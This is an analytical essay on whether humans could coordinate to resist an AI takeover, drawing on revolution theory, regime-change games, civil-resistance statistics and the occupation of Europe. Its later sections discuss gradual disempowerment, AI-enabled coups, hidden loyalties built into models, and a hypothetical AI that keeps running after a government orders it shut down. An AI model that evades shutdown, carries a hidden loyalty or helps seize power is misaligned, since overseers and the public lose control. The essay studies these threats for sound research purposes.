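In Granovetter's square everyone can see who is rioting, but people deciding whether to oppose a government often can't see who else is against it. Kuran (1989) used this in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including some of the revolutionaries. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him, privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

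Kuran argues that people who dislike a government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. Publicly supporting the popular side brings rewards and safety, but people feel uncomfortable supporting something they privately dislike. Each person switches sides when the opposition looks large enough for the discomfort to outweigh the rewards. In one of his examples, everyone publicly supports the government, and nothing changes if people expect the opposition to have less than 20 per cent support. If something persuades them that it has slightly more than that, those who dislike the government most publicly oppose it, others follow, and eventually everyone supports the opposition.

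Discontent can therefore grow for years without visible effect. In Kuran's model, a change in private opinion can prepare the way for a revolution but can't start one alone. He cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent. This finding also fits Apolte's conclusion about Tullock.

Concluding from today's calm that people would never rebel against AI might repeat the CIA's mistake. However, Kuran's mechanism requires hidden opposition, and there is little sign of that among the American public, most of whom readily tell telephone pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Hidden opposition is easier to imagine among people whose careers depend on AI, such as managers who have staked their firms on it or officials who approved its use. Members of the public know that others dislike AI, but they don't know how much those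 others would give up to stop it.

The historical cases may also make sudden revolts look more common than they are, because when people hate a government but keep supporting it in public for decades, there is no revolution to study.

### A regime that everyone could beat

Suppose every engineer at an electricity company has read the same alarming memo at home and privately concluded that the AI running the grid is dangerous. No engineer will be the first to refuse to work with it, because one engineer is easy to dismiss. Then somebody reads the memo aloud at a staff meeting. The engineers learn nothing new about the AI, but each now knows that the others know what the memo says, and that they know she knows it too. This is called common knowledge, and it may make a walkout possible.

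Economists study this question with a simple game of regime change. *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2007) and *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) both start from it. A regime of strength θ falls if at least that share of the population attacks it, so a regime of strength 0.8 falls if at least 80 per cent attack. An attacker loses c whether or not the regime falls, and gains 1 if it does. She ends up with 1 − c if it falls and −c if it survives, while someone who stays at home gets nothing either way. So a person attacks if she thinks the probability that the regime will fall is greater than c.

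If it is common knowledge that the strength is 0.8, the game can end in two ways. Everyone may attack because they expect everyone else to, and the regime falls. Or nobody may attack because nobody expects anyone else to, and the regime survives. Both outcomes are stable, since no single person would do better by acting differently.

Now suppose people have no idea of the regime's strength beforehand, and each gets a private estimate with a small random error. People attack if their estimate is below some cutoff x. Let θ* be the strength at which the regime only just falls. The condition that determines it takes three steps:

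1. At strength θ*, exactly a share θ* of people attack. They are the people whose estimates fall below the cutoff, so the probability that someone's error is less than x − θ* must be θ*.
2. A person whose estimate is exactly x must be indifferent between attacking and staying at home, so she must think the regime will fall with probability c.
3. From her point of view, the true strength is x minus her error, and the regime falls if that is below θ*. This happens if her error is greater than x − θ*, which by step 1 has probability 1 − θ*.

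Therefore c = 1 − θ*, and the regime falls only if its strength is below 1 − c.

The person at the cutoff doesn't know whether she is more or less optimistic than other people, so as far as she can tell, the share who will attack is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Against a strong regime, those odds aren't good enough to make attacking worthwhile.

If c is 0.3, a regime falls only if its strength is below 0.7. A regime of strength 0.8 survives, although everyone would be better off by 0.7 if they all attacked it. This holds however small the errors are, so nearly everyone may know that the strength is almost exactly 0.8 and that they would win easily if they all attacked. They still stay at home because none of them can rely on the others to be confident enough to attack.

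The cost of taking part also matters. If it fell from 0.3 to 0.1, people could bring down any regime with a strength below 0.9, even if nobody's opinion of the regime had changed. If it rose to 0.9, only regimes with a strength below 0.1 would fall. Making protest more dangerous helps a ruler in large part because each person then expects fewer others to join.

In one respect, this version of the game makes revolt easier than it would be in reality, because only people who attack share in the gain. Edmond acknowledges leaving out free-riding and suggests treating it as one of the things that raise c. The regimes between 0.7 and 1 therefore survive only because of the assurance problem, whereas free-riding would also help protect real regimes. On the other hand, the game makes the extreme assumption that people start out with no idea of the regime's strength. If they share enough public information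 about it, the game can again have more than one outcome, and a revolt against a regime of strength 0.8 becomes possible, though not certain.

Angeletos and colleagues extended the game to several rounds, so people can try again. A failed attack discourages them because it shows that the regime was strong enough to survive it. If c is 0.3 and a first attack on the terms above fails, everybody knows that the strength is at least 0.7. There may then be no further attack until people get new information. Angeletos and colleagues expect quiet periods, when no attack is possible, to alternate with tense ones, when a large attack is possible but not certain. Public news can move a population from one to the other.

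People resisting a gradual AI takeover would face a hard choice about when to act. If a strike or boycott came too early and failed, the next one would be harder to organise. But waiting for better information could do just as much harm, because the AI would probably grow stronger as it replaced more of the workers who might strike.

### A divided movement

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) tried to model a conflict over AI directly. One movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help people in their work rather than replace them. It faces a movement for unrestricted use, which in practice means companies, investors and their supporters. So the opponent in this model is a group of people who profit from AI, and needn't include any misaligned AI.

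The human movement has m parts and its rival has n. The rival is s times as strong in total, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part, and the odds in each battle match the relative strength of the two parts. The movement wins the conflict if it gets n victories ahead before it falls m behind. If x = sm/n, its chance of winning is

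q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) if x is exactly 1. Against a rival that is twice as strong and has ten parts, the results are as follows.

| Parts in the movement | Strength of each part compared with one of the rival's | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 83% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.5 times | 71% | 0.84 |
| 5 | equal | 50% | 0.33 |
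| 10 | half | 33% | 0.001 |

A movement split into ten parts is almost certain to lose to an opponent that it would probably beat if it were united. However, the table shows the movement doing slightly better in two parts than in one. This is because, in this model, a fully united movement loses the whole conflict if it loses the opening battle, while a movement in two parts can recover. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best only against a sufficiently strong rival. For a rival in ten parts, the formula puts that threshold at about two and a half times the movement's strength.

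The optimistic figure of 0.80 also depends on the rival being divided into ten parts. Against a united rival of the same total strength, even a fully united movement would win only one time in three. Technology companies compete with each other, so it is reasonable to assume some division when they are the opponents. That assumption would be much less safe for AI systems that were trying to take over and could coordinate well.

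The formula makes other assumptions that have the same effect: the parts of a divided movement never help each other, the total strength of each side never changes, and a larger movement doesn't attract new members by winning. Artists and lawyers can support each other's court cases without merging into one organisation, and such an alliance would presumably do better than the formula suggests.

Park and Tegmark then ask whether the parts would agree to unite. Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member now, while the benefits of victory come later. As in Tullock's rule, a member agrees if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value she puts on those later benefits, exceeds her sacrifice. If uniting ten parts into five raises the chance from 0.001 to 0.33, she should agree if she values victory at more than about three times her sacrifice.

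They list five kinds of member who would refuse:

- Myopic members care too little about the future.
- Naive members underestimate what they would lose if the other side won.
- Collaborationists expect to gain if the other side wins.
- Defeatists think the movement will lose whatever they do.
- Complacent members think it will win without them.

People tend to wait and see. Digital artists who thought in 2022 that the talk about AI art was overblown were competing with much better image generators within a year.

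However, Park and Tegmark's model gives every member a veto. If one refuses, the whole movement stays divided, so each member's decision changes the chance of winning by the full difference between a united and a divided movement. This leaves out the main difficulty in a movement of ten million, where one citizen's refusal changes almost nothing. The model is more believable for the leaders of a few unions and campaign groups than for their members.

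The historical support is thin, and Park and Tegmark call it preliminary. They describe three military campaigns in which a divided side lost. In one, a British force of 36,000 routed 150,000 Italian troops in Libya, whose scattered positions couldn't support each other. They also describe two campaigns by the packaging and plastics industries that, in their view, split environmentalists by promoting litter collection and recycling. These examples were chosen to fit the argument. Testing it would also require counting the divided movements that won and the united ones that lost, and estimating how strong each side was.

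### What would help people coordinate

A public event that everyone sees and interprets in the same way would probably do the most to help people act together. Millions of people who discover a danger separately may do nothing, because none of them knows what the others have seen. Anyone could read about the rogue AI incidents of summer 2026, but it took technical knowledge to judge what they meant, and even Anthropic changed its mind. If a government went on live television to order an AI system to shut down, and the system was still running the next morning, people would disagree far less about what it meant.

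Such an event might also frighten people into staying at home. It would be common knowledge that the AI was dangerous, but also that it had just defied a government. In the regime-change game, people attack a regime when they think it is weak enough to beat, so news that it is stronger than they thought discourages them. The best warning for encouraging resistance would therefore be an AI's failed attempt to seize power.

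People can also prepare before any event by signing a conditional pledge, which binds them only if enough others sign and so removes most of the risk of acting alone. Engineers might pledge to stop maintaining a data centre if 80 per cent of their colleagues agreed to do the same. Such a pledge works well against the assurance problem if signing is itself safe, but it does not stop an engineer from holding back in the hope that enough of her colleagues will sign without her.

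Olson's remedy for free-riding was compulsion, and unions have long used a version of it. Park and Tegmark describe how the Writers Guild of America won significant protections against AI in 2023 after a 146-day strike. The guild was a single organisation with a clear list of members and rules against working during a strike, and its members knew they would have to keep dealing with each other afterwards. It is much easier to imagine a few such groups in power stations and chip factories holding out against an AI than a whole population doing so, and they would have more leverage.

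Some evidence also suggests that people cooperate more than the theory of free-riding predicts. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, objected to Olson that real groups meet repeatedly, talk, and learn who can be trusted. Tännsjö reviews laboratory experiments in which people who could communicate made promises and tended to keep them, even when they would have gained by breaking them. The stakes in a laboratory are small and participants don't risk prison, so these results are encouraging mainly for groups whose members know each other. Tännsjö also reports that people prefer to improve their own position individually if they think they can, even when they believe their group's treatment is unjust. People who hope to benefit from AI by buying shares or getting a job with the hedge fund are therefore unlikely to join a strike.

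A pledge would also need a trigger, which is hard to choose. Park and Tegmark warn that a commitment to act only after clear signs of danger may come too late, because by then people may have lost the jobs that gave them leverage. But a vague or early trigger would bring back the original problem, because anyone who thought it had arrived would have to wonder whether others agreed. A fairly good compromise would be a visible event well before AI can do without people, such as a law or contract that removes the last human engineers' power to switch off a grid's AI.

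## How have people resisted dictators and occupiers?

Strikes and uprisings have brought down many governments, including some that looked secure a few months earlier, so people can sometimes overcome the obstacles to acting together. The best-known attempt to measure how often they succeed began at a workshop in 2006. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth heard claims at the workshop that unarmed resistance could work better than armed revolt, but kept thinking of places where unarmed resistance had failed, such as Hungary in 1956 and Tiananmen Square. Another participant, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question.

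### Counting victories

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to remove a regime, expel a foreign occupier or secede. The study left out movements for social reform, such as the American civil rights movement. It also left out spontaneous riots, because a campaign had to be a sustained effort with recognisable leaders.

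For the nonviolent cases, Stephan and Chenoweth searched the scholarly literature, checked the results against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts what they had missed. They took most of the violent cases from an existing list of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Many movements used both methods, so classifying each as violent or nonviolent is a simplification. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Later versions of the dataset allow only one year from the campaign's peak, which is why they count India's struggle for independence as a partial success.

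By this measure 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found almost the same result among the 565 campaigns that had ended by then:

| Outcome | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, such as major concessions | 16% | 12% |
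| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth's explanation is mainly about numbers. A pensioner can join a boycott but probably not a guerrilla band, so unarmed movements tend to be larger and include a wider range of people. Some members will have relatives in the army or the civil service.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

In 2013 Chenoweth reported that no government in the data had withstood a challenge by 3.5 per cent of its population during a single peak event, a finding activists have repeated ever since. In the United States, 3.5 per cent would be nearly 12 million people.

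Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns against treating participation by 3.5 per cent of the population as a target. The figure describes past movements and doesn't guarantee that future ones will succeed. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as the size of the crowd, and a movement often needs them before it can draw a large one. Bahrain's uprising, which began in 2011, failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part. Harvard Magazine mentions a second exception, Brunei, which the Center for American Progress dates to 1962. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent.

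The rule may also partly reverse cause and effect. If people hide their opposition until a government looks weak, as Kuran argued, the largest crowds will gather when the government is already collapsing. Organisers who brought 3.5 per cent of the population to the capital against a confident government couldn't expect the same result.

In remarks that the Commons Library reproduces, Chenoweth adds that the people protesting in the streets are usually a small share of a movement's supporters. But wide support doesn't guarantee large protests, so the 64 per cent of Americans who think AI is developing too quickly shouldn't be counted as protesters, even though they are eighteen times the required number.

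### Why movements now lose more often

From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and 65 per cent did in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded. Armed campaigns have done even worse, at 8 per cent, so protesters would not obviously improve their chances by taking up weapons.

More recent figures don't show a recovery. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) reports that 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 succeeded, or 46 per cent, but this average includes the very successful 1990s. Harvard's Ash Center, in *Nonviolent Action Lab*, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010, though this figure covers a narrower group of movements and may use a stricter standard of success. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists a version of the main dataset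 that runs to 2021, with no release date.

The youth protests of 2024 and 2025 had mixed results. In Bangladesh the government killed hundreds of people in July 2024, and public outrage forced the prime minister to flee the country in August. Protesters also toppled governments in Nepal and Madagascar, although the army then took power in Madagascar. Kenya's government killed dozens of protesters and stayed in power. In Tanzania a crackdown after the 2025 election killed more than a thousand people.

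In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the decline mostly on the movements themselves. In the 1990s the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but since 2010 the average had been only 1.3 per cent. Organisers relied too much on marches and too little on strikes, which do more economic damage. Social media let them gather large crowds within days, before they had built an organisation that could negotiate or keep going, and made it easier for governments to watch them. More than half of the movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and governments could use the violence to justify repression.

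By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments had learned. Fewer soldiers and police now change sides, because rulers train them not to, purge officers they distrust, and sometimes bring in foreigners to carry out the worst repression. Autocrats also share intelligence and advice. The two explanations fit together, since a march that stops no factories gives a police officer little reason to think the government will fall.

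*Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) points out that elected leaders who gradually dismantle democracy are often popular. In a polarised country, many voters who dislike what such a leader is doing still won't join a movement they associate with the other party. Resisting a gradual AI takeover would probably resemble these cases more than a revolt against a hated dictator, since many people would like the AI.

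### The movements nobody counted

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged from the start that their data probably overrepresented successful campaigns. Large, mature campaigns get reported, but if the police arrest twelve organisers before the first march, historians may find no record of the campaign. A small guerrilla war that fails usually leaves more evidence because people die in it.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much this might matter. He reran the statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found that the advantage of nonviolence wasn't statistically significant by itself in three of the eight main ones. He then took the most comprehensive of the other five, which covered 134 campaigns, and added invented nonviolent failures modelled on real ones. Adding one was usually enough to remove the statistical significance.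 Dworschak concludes that these models can't establish that nonviolence is superior, not that it fails.

That is less damaging than it sounds. In the same 134 campaigns, 29 of 50 nonviolent ones succeeded (58 per cent), compared with 23 of 84 violent ones (27 per cent). For the nonviolent success rate to be as low as the violent one, historians would have to have missed about 56 nonviolent failures, more than all the nonviolent campaigns in the sample. The gap is large, but with so few cases nobody can be confident that nonviolence caused it. Movements may choose peaceful methods where they are already likely to win.

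Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that the book misreported some results and that the data do not clearly support a large advantage for nonviolent resistance. Chenoweth and Stephan posted corrected tables in April 2026 and defended their finding in an August working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

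The success rates cover only populations that had already organised a mass campaign, and so had largely overcome the free-rider and assurance problems. For the question of whether humans would rebel against AI, this limitation matters more than which method is better. If only one in five populations with good reason to revolt got that far, and half of those won, one in ten would overthrow its rulers. The one in five is invented and nobody knows the real proportion, but it is certainly below one, so a success rate of 51 per cent (or 34 per cent) overstates the chance that an oppressed population will free itself.

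### When the police stop obeying

A dictator needs soldiers, police, officials and workers to arrest demonstrators, collect taxes and drive the trains. If enough of them refuse, he has no way of making the rest obey. Stephan and Chenoweth found that among campaigns facing violent repression, large-scale defections by security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success. This figure probably overstates the effect of defections, since soldiers are more likely to desert a government that is about to fall anyway.

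Such defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half won without them. Other groups can withdraw their support instead. In South Africa many white business owners turned against apartheid after years of strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan professional associations and unions stopped cooperating with Omar al-Bashir before he fell in 2019.

Serbia is the standard example of police deciding the outcome. In September 2000 President Slobodan Milošević lost an election and refused to accept the result. On 5 October huge crowds from all over the country gathered in Belgrade, and police officers ignored an order to fire on them. Some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Chenoweth thinks the officers also realised that their long-term interests lay with the protesters. Milošević conceded within days.

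Bahrain's uprising was far larger in proportion to the population than most successful ones, but the security forces stayed loyal to the monarchy. The royal family and most of the police and soldiers were Sunni Muslims, and many of the police and soldiers were recruited abroad. Most of the protesters came from the Shia majority, whom the state largely kept out of those jobs, so few of the police and soldiers would have had relatives among the protesters. In March 2011 Saudi Arabia sent troops to support the monarchy, and Bahraini forces cleared the protesters' camp in the capital two days later. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) provides some statistical support for the idea that this kind of social distance matters. It reports that campaigns made up entirely of excluded ethnic groups succeed less often than those of privileged groups, although nonviolence still worked better than violence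 for the excluded groups.

Soldiers also have an assurance problem. An officer who refuses to shoot may face a court martial if he acts alone, but he may escape one if a thousand others refuse with him, because there may be nobody left to try them. A large and varied crowd helps partly because each officer can see that his colleagues are looking at it too and may also be reluctant to shoot.

### Life under German occupation

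Like any ruler, the Germans who occupied western Europe in 1940 needed local people to run the countries for them. But they had brought their own army, and its soldiers had no relatives among the Dutch or the French. The people under occupation could refuse to work, but they had little hope of winning over the troops.

The German occupiers depended heavily on local staff. In Denmark they left the king, the parliament and the police in place, and at first supervised nearly four million people with a civilian staff of roughly a hundred. In mid-1942 they had about 3,000 German police in the occupied part of France, while the French state had around 100,000 police of its own. On 16 and 17 July of that year, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for the Germans, who could hardly have done it alone. The plan had been to arrest about twice as many, but thousands escaped, some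 because individual policemen had leaked a warning.

Few people joined an organised resistance. The historian Robert Paxton, in *Vichy France* (1972), estimated that about 2 per cent of French adults, or some 400,000 people, took an active part, and that perhaps 10 per cent were willing to risk reading an underground newspaper. The 2 per cent figure is based on official recognition after the war, so it misses many people who hid a fugitive for a night and never applied for a certificate. But even if the true number was twice as high, about 96 per cent of adults took no active part.

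Resistance could still be large and public. In February 1941 German police seized more than 400 young Jewish men in Amsterdam. Communist organisers called a strike. Tram drivers stopped work on the morning of 25 February, and when people saw no trams, they knew something was happening. Dockers, shipbuilders and office workers walked out, and the strike spread to nearby towns. The usual estimate is 300,000 strikers, or about 3.4 per cent of the Dutch population. The Germans declared martial law, killed nine people and ended the strike within three days. They released none of the men, nearly all of whom died in the camps, and later murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. The strike showed Dutch people that many others shared their anger, but it didn't change German policy.

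Norway's teachers chose a narrower aim and achieved it. In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, head of the collaborationist government, ordered all teachers into a new union that he controlled, as part of a plan to reorganise society on fascist lines. An underground group circulated a short statement of refusal and asked teachers to post it on the same day, so that nobody would have to go first. Between 8,000 and 12,000 of about 14,000 teachers did. The government closed the schools, arrested about 1,100 teachers and sent about 500 to forced labour in the Arctic. Most of the others held out, and parents sent tens of thousands of letters of protest. Quisling couldn't run the schools without teachers, so he let them return to work without joining the union, and the last prisoners came home that autumn. His wider plan for the professions collapsed, but he stayed in office for three more years.

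In 1943, Danes helped most of the country's Jews escape to Sweden. The Danish government had stopped cooperating with Germany after a summer of strikes and sabotage, and Germany planned to arrest the Jews on the night of 1 October. Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians a few days earlier. Neighbours, doctors and clergy hid people, and fishermen took more than 7,000 of them to Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500, most of whom survived the war. The Danes were brave, but the rescue also succeeded because they didn't have to defeat the Germans or persuade them of anything. Sweden was safe and only a few miles away, there were few people to move, and the German authorities didn't search very hard.

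### Why most people complied

In October 1941 members of the French resistance killed the German commander in Nantes, and the Germans shot 48 hostages in reply. In June 1944 an SS unit murdered more than 600 villagers at Oradour-sur-Glane. Reprisals like these meant that much of the harm from joining a revolt fell on other people. Concern for others can make joining worthwhile when only the volunteer is at risk, but the reprisals made it a reason not to join.

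Ordinary needs mattered just as much. People had to eat and earn wages, and in 1940 it looked as if Germany had won the war, so resisting seemed unlikely to achieve anything. About 1.5 million French soldiers were prisoners in Germany, and their families had reason to avoid trouble. Officials often told themselves that they could protect the public better by staying than by letting a fanatic replace them, and sometimes they were right.

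The Germans also moved in small administrative steps in the Netherlands. In October 1940 they had Dutch civil servants fill in a form stating whether they were Jewish, and nearly all did so. In November the Jewish officials lost their posts. In January 1941 the Germans ordered every Jew to register, and in the summer of 1942 they began using the register to organise deportations. A clerk who signed the first form probably couldn't have imagined the deportations, and by the time he could, refusing was far more dangerous. People who handed decisions to AI one contract at a time might be in a similar position.

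Some people did more than comply. A minority were convinced fascists or thought that Germany was the only protection against communism. Others wanted a promotion, a contract or revenge on a neighbour. Quisling's party never had more than about 45,000 members in Norway, a country of three million, but that was enough to fill many important posts. Far more people did business with the occupiers.

Resistance grew when obeying meant greater hardship and a German defeat became more likely. In February 1943, just after the German surrender at Stalingrad, the French government began conscripting young men to work in Germany. Thousands of them fled to the hills, where many joined armed groups, but more than 600,000 French workers still went to Germany.

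### What ended the occupations

Outside armies did more than resistance groups to free the countries Nazi Germany occupied. France was still occupied when the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, although resistance groups then helped them by cutting railways and telephone lines and delaying German reinforcements. Denmark and Norway remained occupied until Germany surrendered in May 1945. Germany still had roughly 350,000 troops in Norway then, more than any Norwegian force could have driven out.

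The Paris police, who had carried out the arrests of July 1942, went on strike on 15 August 1944 and joined an armed uprising four days later. This was a mass defection of the kind Chenoweth describes, and it helped free the city. But Allied troops were approaching by then, and French and American divisions arrived within a week. Another uprising had begun in Warsaw on 1 August, but the Soviet army stopped across the river. The Germans crushed the revolt after two months, killing at least 150,000 civilians.

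Yugoslavia is the best counterexample. Communist-led partisans there built an army of several hundred thousand and liberated much of the country themselves. However, they had British and American supplies, Soviet troops helped them take Belgrade, and Germany was fighting much larger enemies at the same time. The war also killed around a million Yugoslavs, and few populations would knowingly accept losses on that scale.

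Occupied peoples could obstruct their rulers, save lives and occasionally defeat a particular policy, but they generally needed someone else to defeat the occupying army. If AI took over a single country, its people might still hope for help from abroad, but after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside army to help them.

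## Would revolt still work if rulers no longer needed people?

Much of the successful resistance of the past century worked by withholding something a ruler needed. Quisling gave way to Norway's teachers because he couldn't run the schools without them, and Milošević lost power once his police stopped obeying orders. The success rates of past campaigns therefore come from a time when every ruler needed many people. If AI could teach, police and fight, people would have as much reason to revolt as before, but refusing to work would do the government little harm.

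### Why governments and companies serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues built *Gradual Disempowerment* around this dependence. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, spend money or choose what to read. They also steer them without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought. A company that wants staff has to pay them, and a government that wants taxes, soldiers and clerks needs a population that is reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that runs without human labour and thought.

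Under the argument's next assumption, AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. People lose their wages, and with them their power to strike and much of their influence as customers. Governments start to get most of their revenue from AI companies, so they lose little if citizens are poor or angry. AI also replaces officials and police officers, who might have refused orders.

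Culture changes more subtly. In the past, an idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an idea however badly its human believers fared. One example might be the idea that people should hand over power to AI as quickly as possible.

People who are losing in one of these areas normally defend themselves through another. Voters can vote to tax a rich company, and workers can pay for a political party. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections could make matters worse. AI companies could spend money lobbying for weaker rules and then profit from them, while AI-written media persuaded voters that this was natural. No AI would have to plan this. By the end, people could no longer command resources or influence events, and might not be able to keep themselves alive.

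Oil provides a partial test of the claim about governments. Several states that live on oil money tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy more than fifty years after finding it, but it was a democracy before then and still needs Norwegians to work. Good institutions can evidently survive when a government stops needing its people in one way, but no country has stopped needing them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers all at once.

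### Wouldn't people notice and stop it?

The argument can hold even if people see what is happening. They would have to act through their jobs, money, votes or influence on other people, and they would be losing all of these. A firm or country that held back on its own would fall behind its competitors. People might also come to object less if AI produced most of what they read and watched.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out organised resistance. He points out that it includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. They mention revolution only briefly, he says, and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. He thinks a smooth transition is unlikely because earlier periods of disruptive technology produced revolts. English textile workers known as Luddites broke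 machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

Jedlička expects a similar conflict over AI, between people whose jobs and investments depend on it and people it has displaced. Some opponents have already gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data companies use to train their models. He notes that the workers at risk this time include many skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than farm labourers did.

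These precedents are better evidence that people would revolt than that they would win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better, since farmers in parts of southern England were slow to bring threshing machines back. But those farmers gave up little, because they could hire men to thresh by hand quite cheaply. A government that gave up AI might lose far more. Still, unlike a strike, machine-breaking can hurt an owner who has no use for the machine-breakers' labour.

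Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes a different criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If human labour became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, those systems would truthfully warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small, whose members deal with each other repeatedly, should be able to agree to prevent it. Because the change would be slow, people would also have time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

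Kulveit replied that formal power often stops being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit also thinks that the person nominally in charge of a large state or company is often more its servant than its master. AI systems that served the American government as an institution might leave its human leaders to approve whatever the systems decided. If the systems served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which he expects citizens and the state itself to fight.

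Another participant in that discussion pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave up what was left more peacefully, having seen what happened to those who resisted. If today's leaders are the kings in this comparison, some would probably fight, and the takeover would be more visible than the paper suggests.

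One of Kulveit's co-authors thought leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader could accept a deal that kept him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI could do as it pleased with whatever he had owned. Each such deal would make it harder for others to compete without one. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

In his original post, Davidson had already tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them unwelcome truths. In this scenario, rival governments want to make binding agreements but won't let each other's AI inspect their systems closely enough to verify promises. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought it unlikely on such a scale.

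His objection offers reassurance that humans would stay in control, but much less that popular revolt would still work. On his own account, most people would still lose their wages and the influence that came with them. They would then depend on the goodwill of a small elite, or on property the state could take away. As another of Kulveit's co-authors observed, someone who loses her savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

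### A coup with very few helpers

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster route to the same result in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Seizing a country today requires soldiers to take government buildings and officials to run the country afterwards, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. Capable AI could replace most of these people.

They see three main ways this could happen. A head of state might fill the army and ministries with AI systems that openly obey him alone. Somebody at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later adopts, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they help to design. Or a small group might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan the coup, break into computer networks and develop weapons.

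The need for many helpers has probably provided much protection against plots, because any helper could expose one. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. If AI reduces the number needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully, so their chances are better in both cases, but the difference would remain large.

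Copies of one AI model, however, do not make independent decisions. If one copy obeys or refuses an order to fire on a crowd, the others will probably do the same. Developers who reliably trained a model to refuse to help with coups could therefore provide as much protection as thousands of reluctant soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that models must refuse such help, together with checks for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems.

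Such a coup would put a person in charge, at least at first. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that it would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, since the plotter would have to trust his AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them. This seems right, because a colonel who might have betrayed him to parliament might also have noticed that the AI had stopped following his orders.

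### What AI has done to protest so far

Every government still needs police, but some evidence from China suggests that AI reduces how many it wants. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats across China between 2014 and 2020 with a government database of almost three million purchasing contracts. They identified purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI, and compared what local police and security agencies bought before and after unrest.

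Unrest led security agencies to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, its security agencies' facial-recognition contracts rose in the next quarter by about 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have increased both unrest and purchases in some places. To address this, Beraja and colleagues predicted unrest from 18 weather measurements, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Weather affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with what the police buy. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

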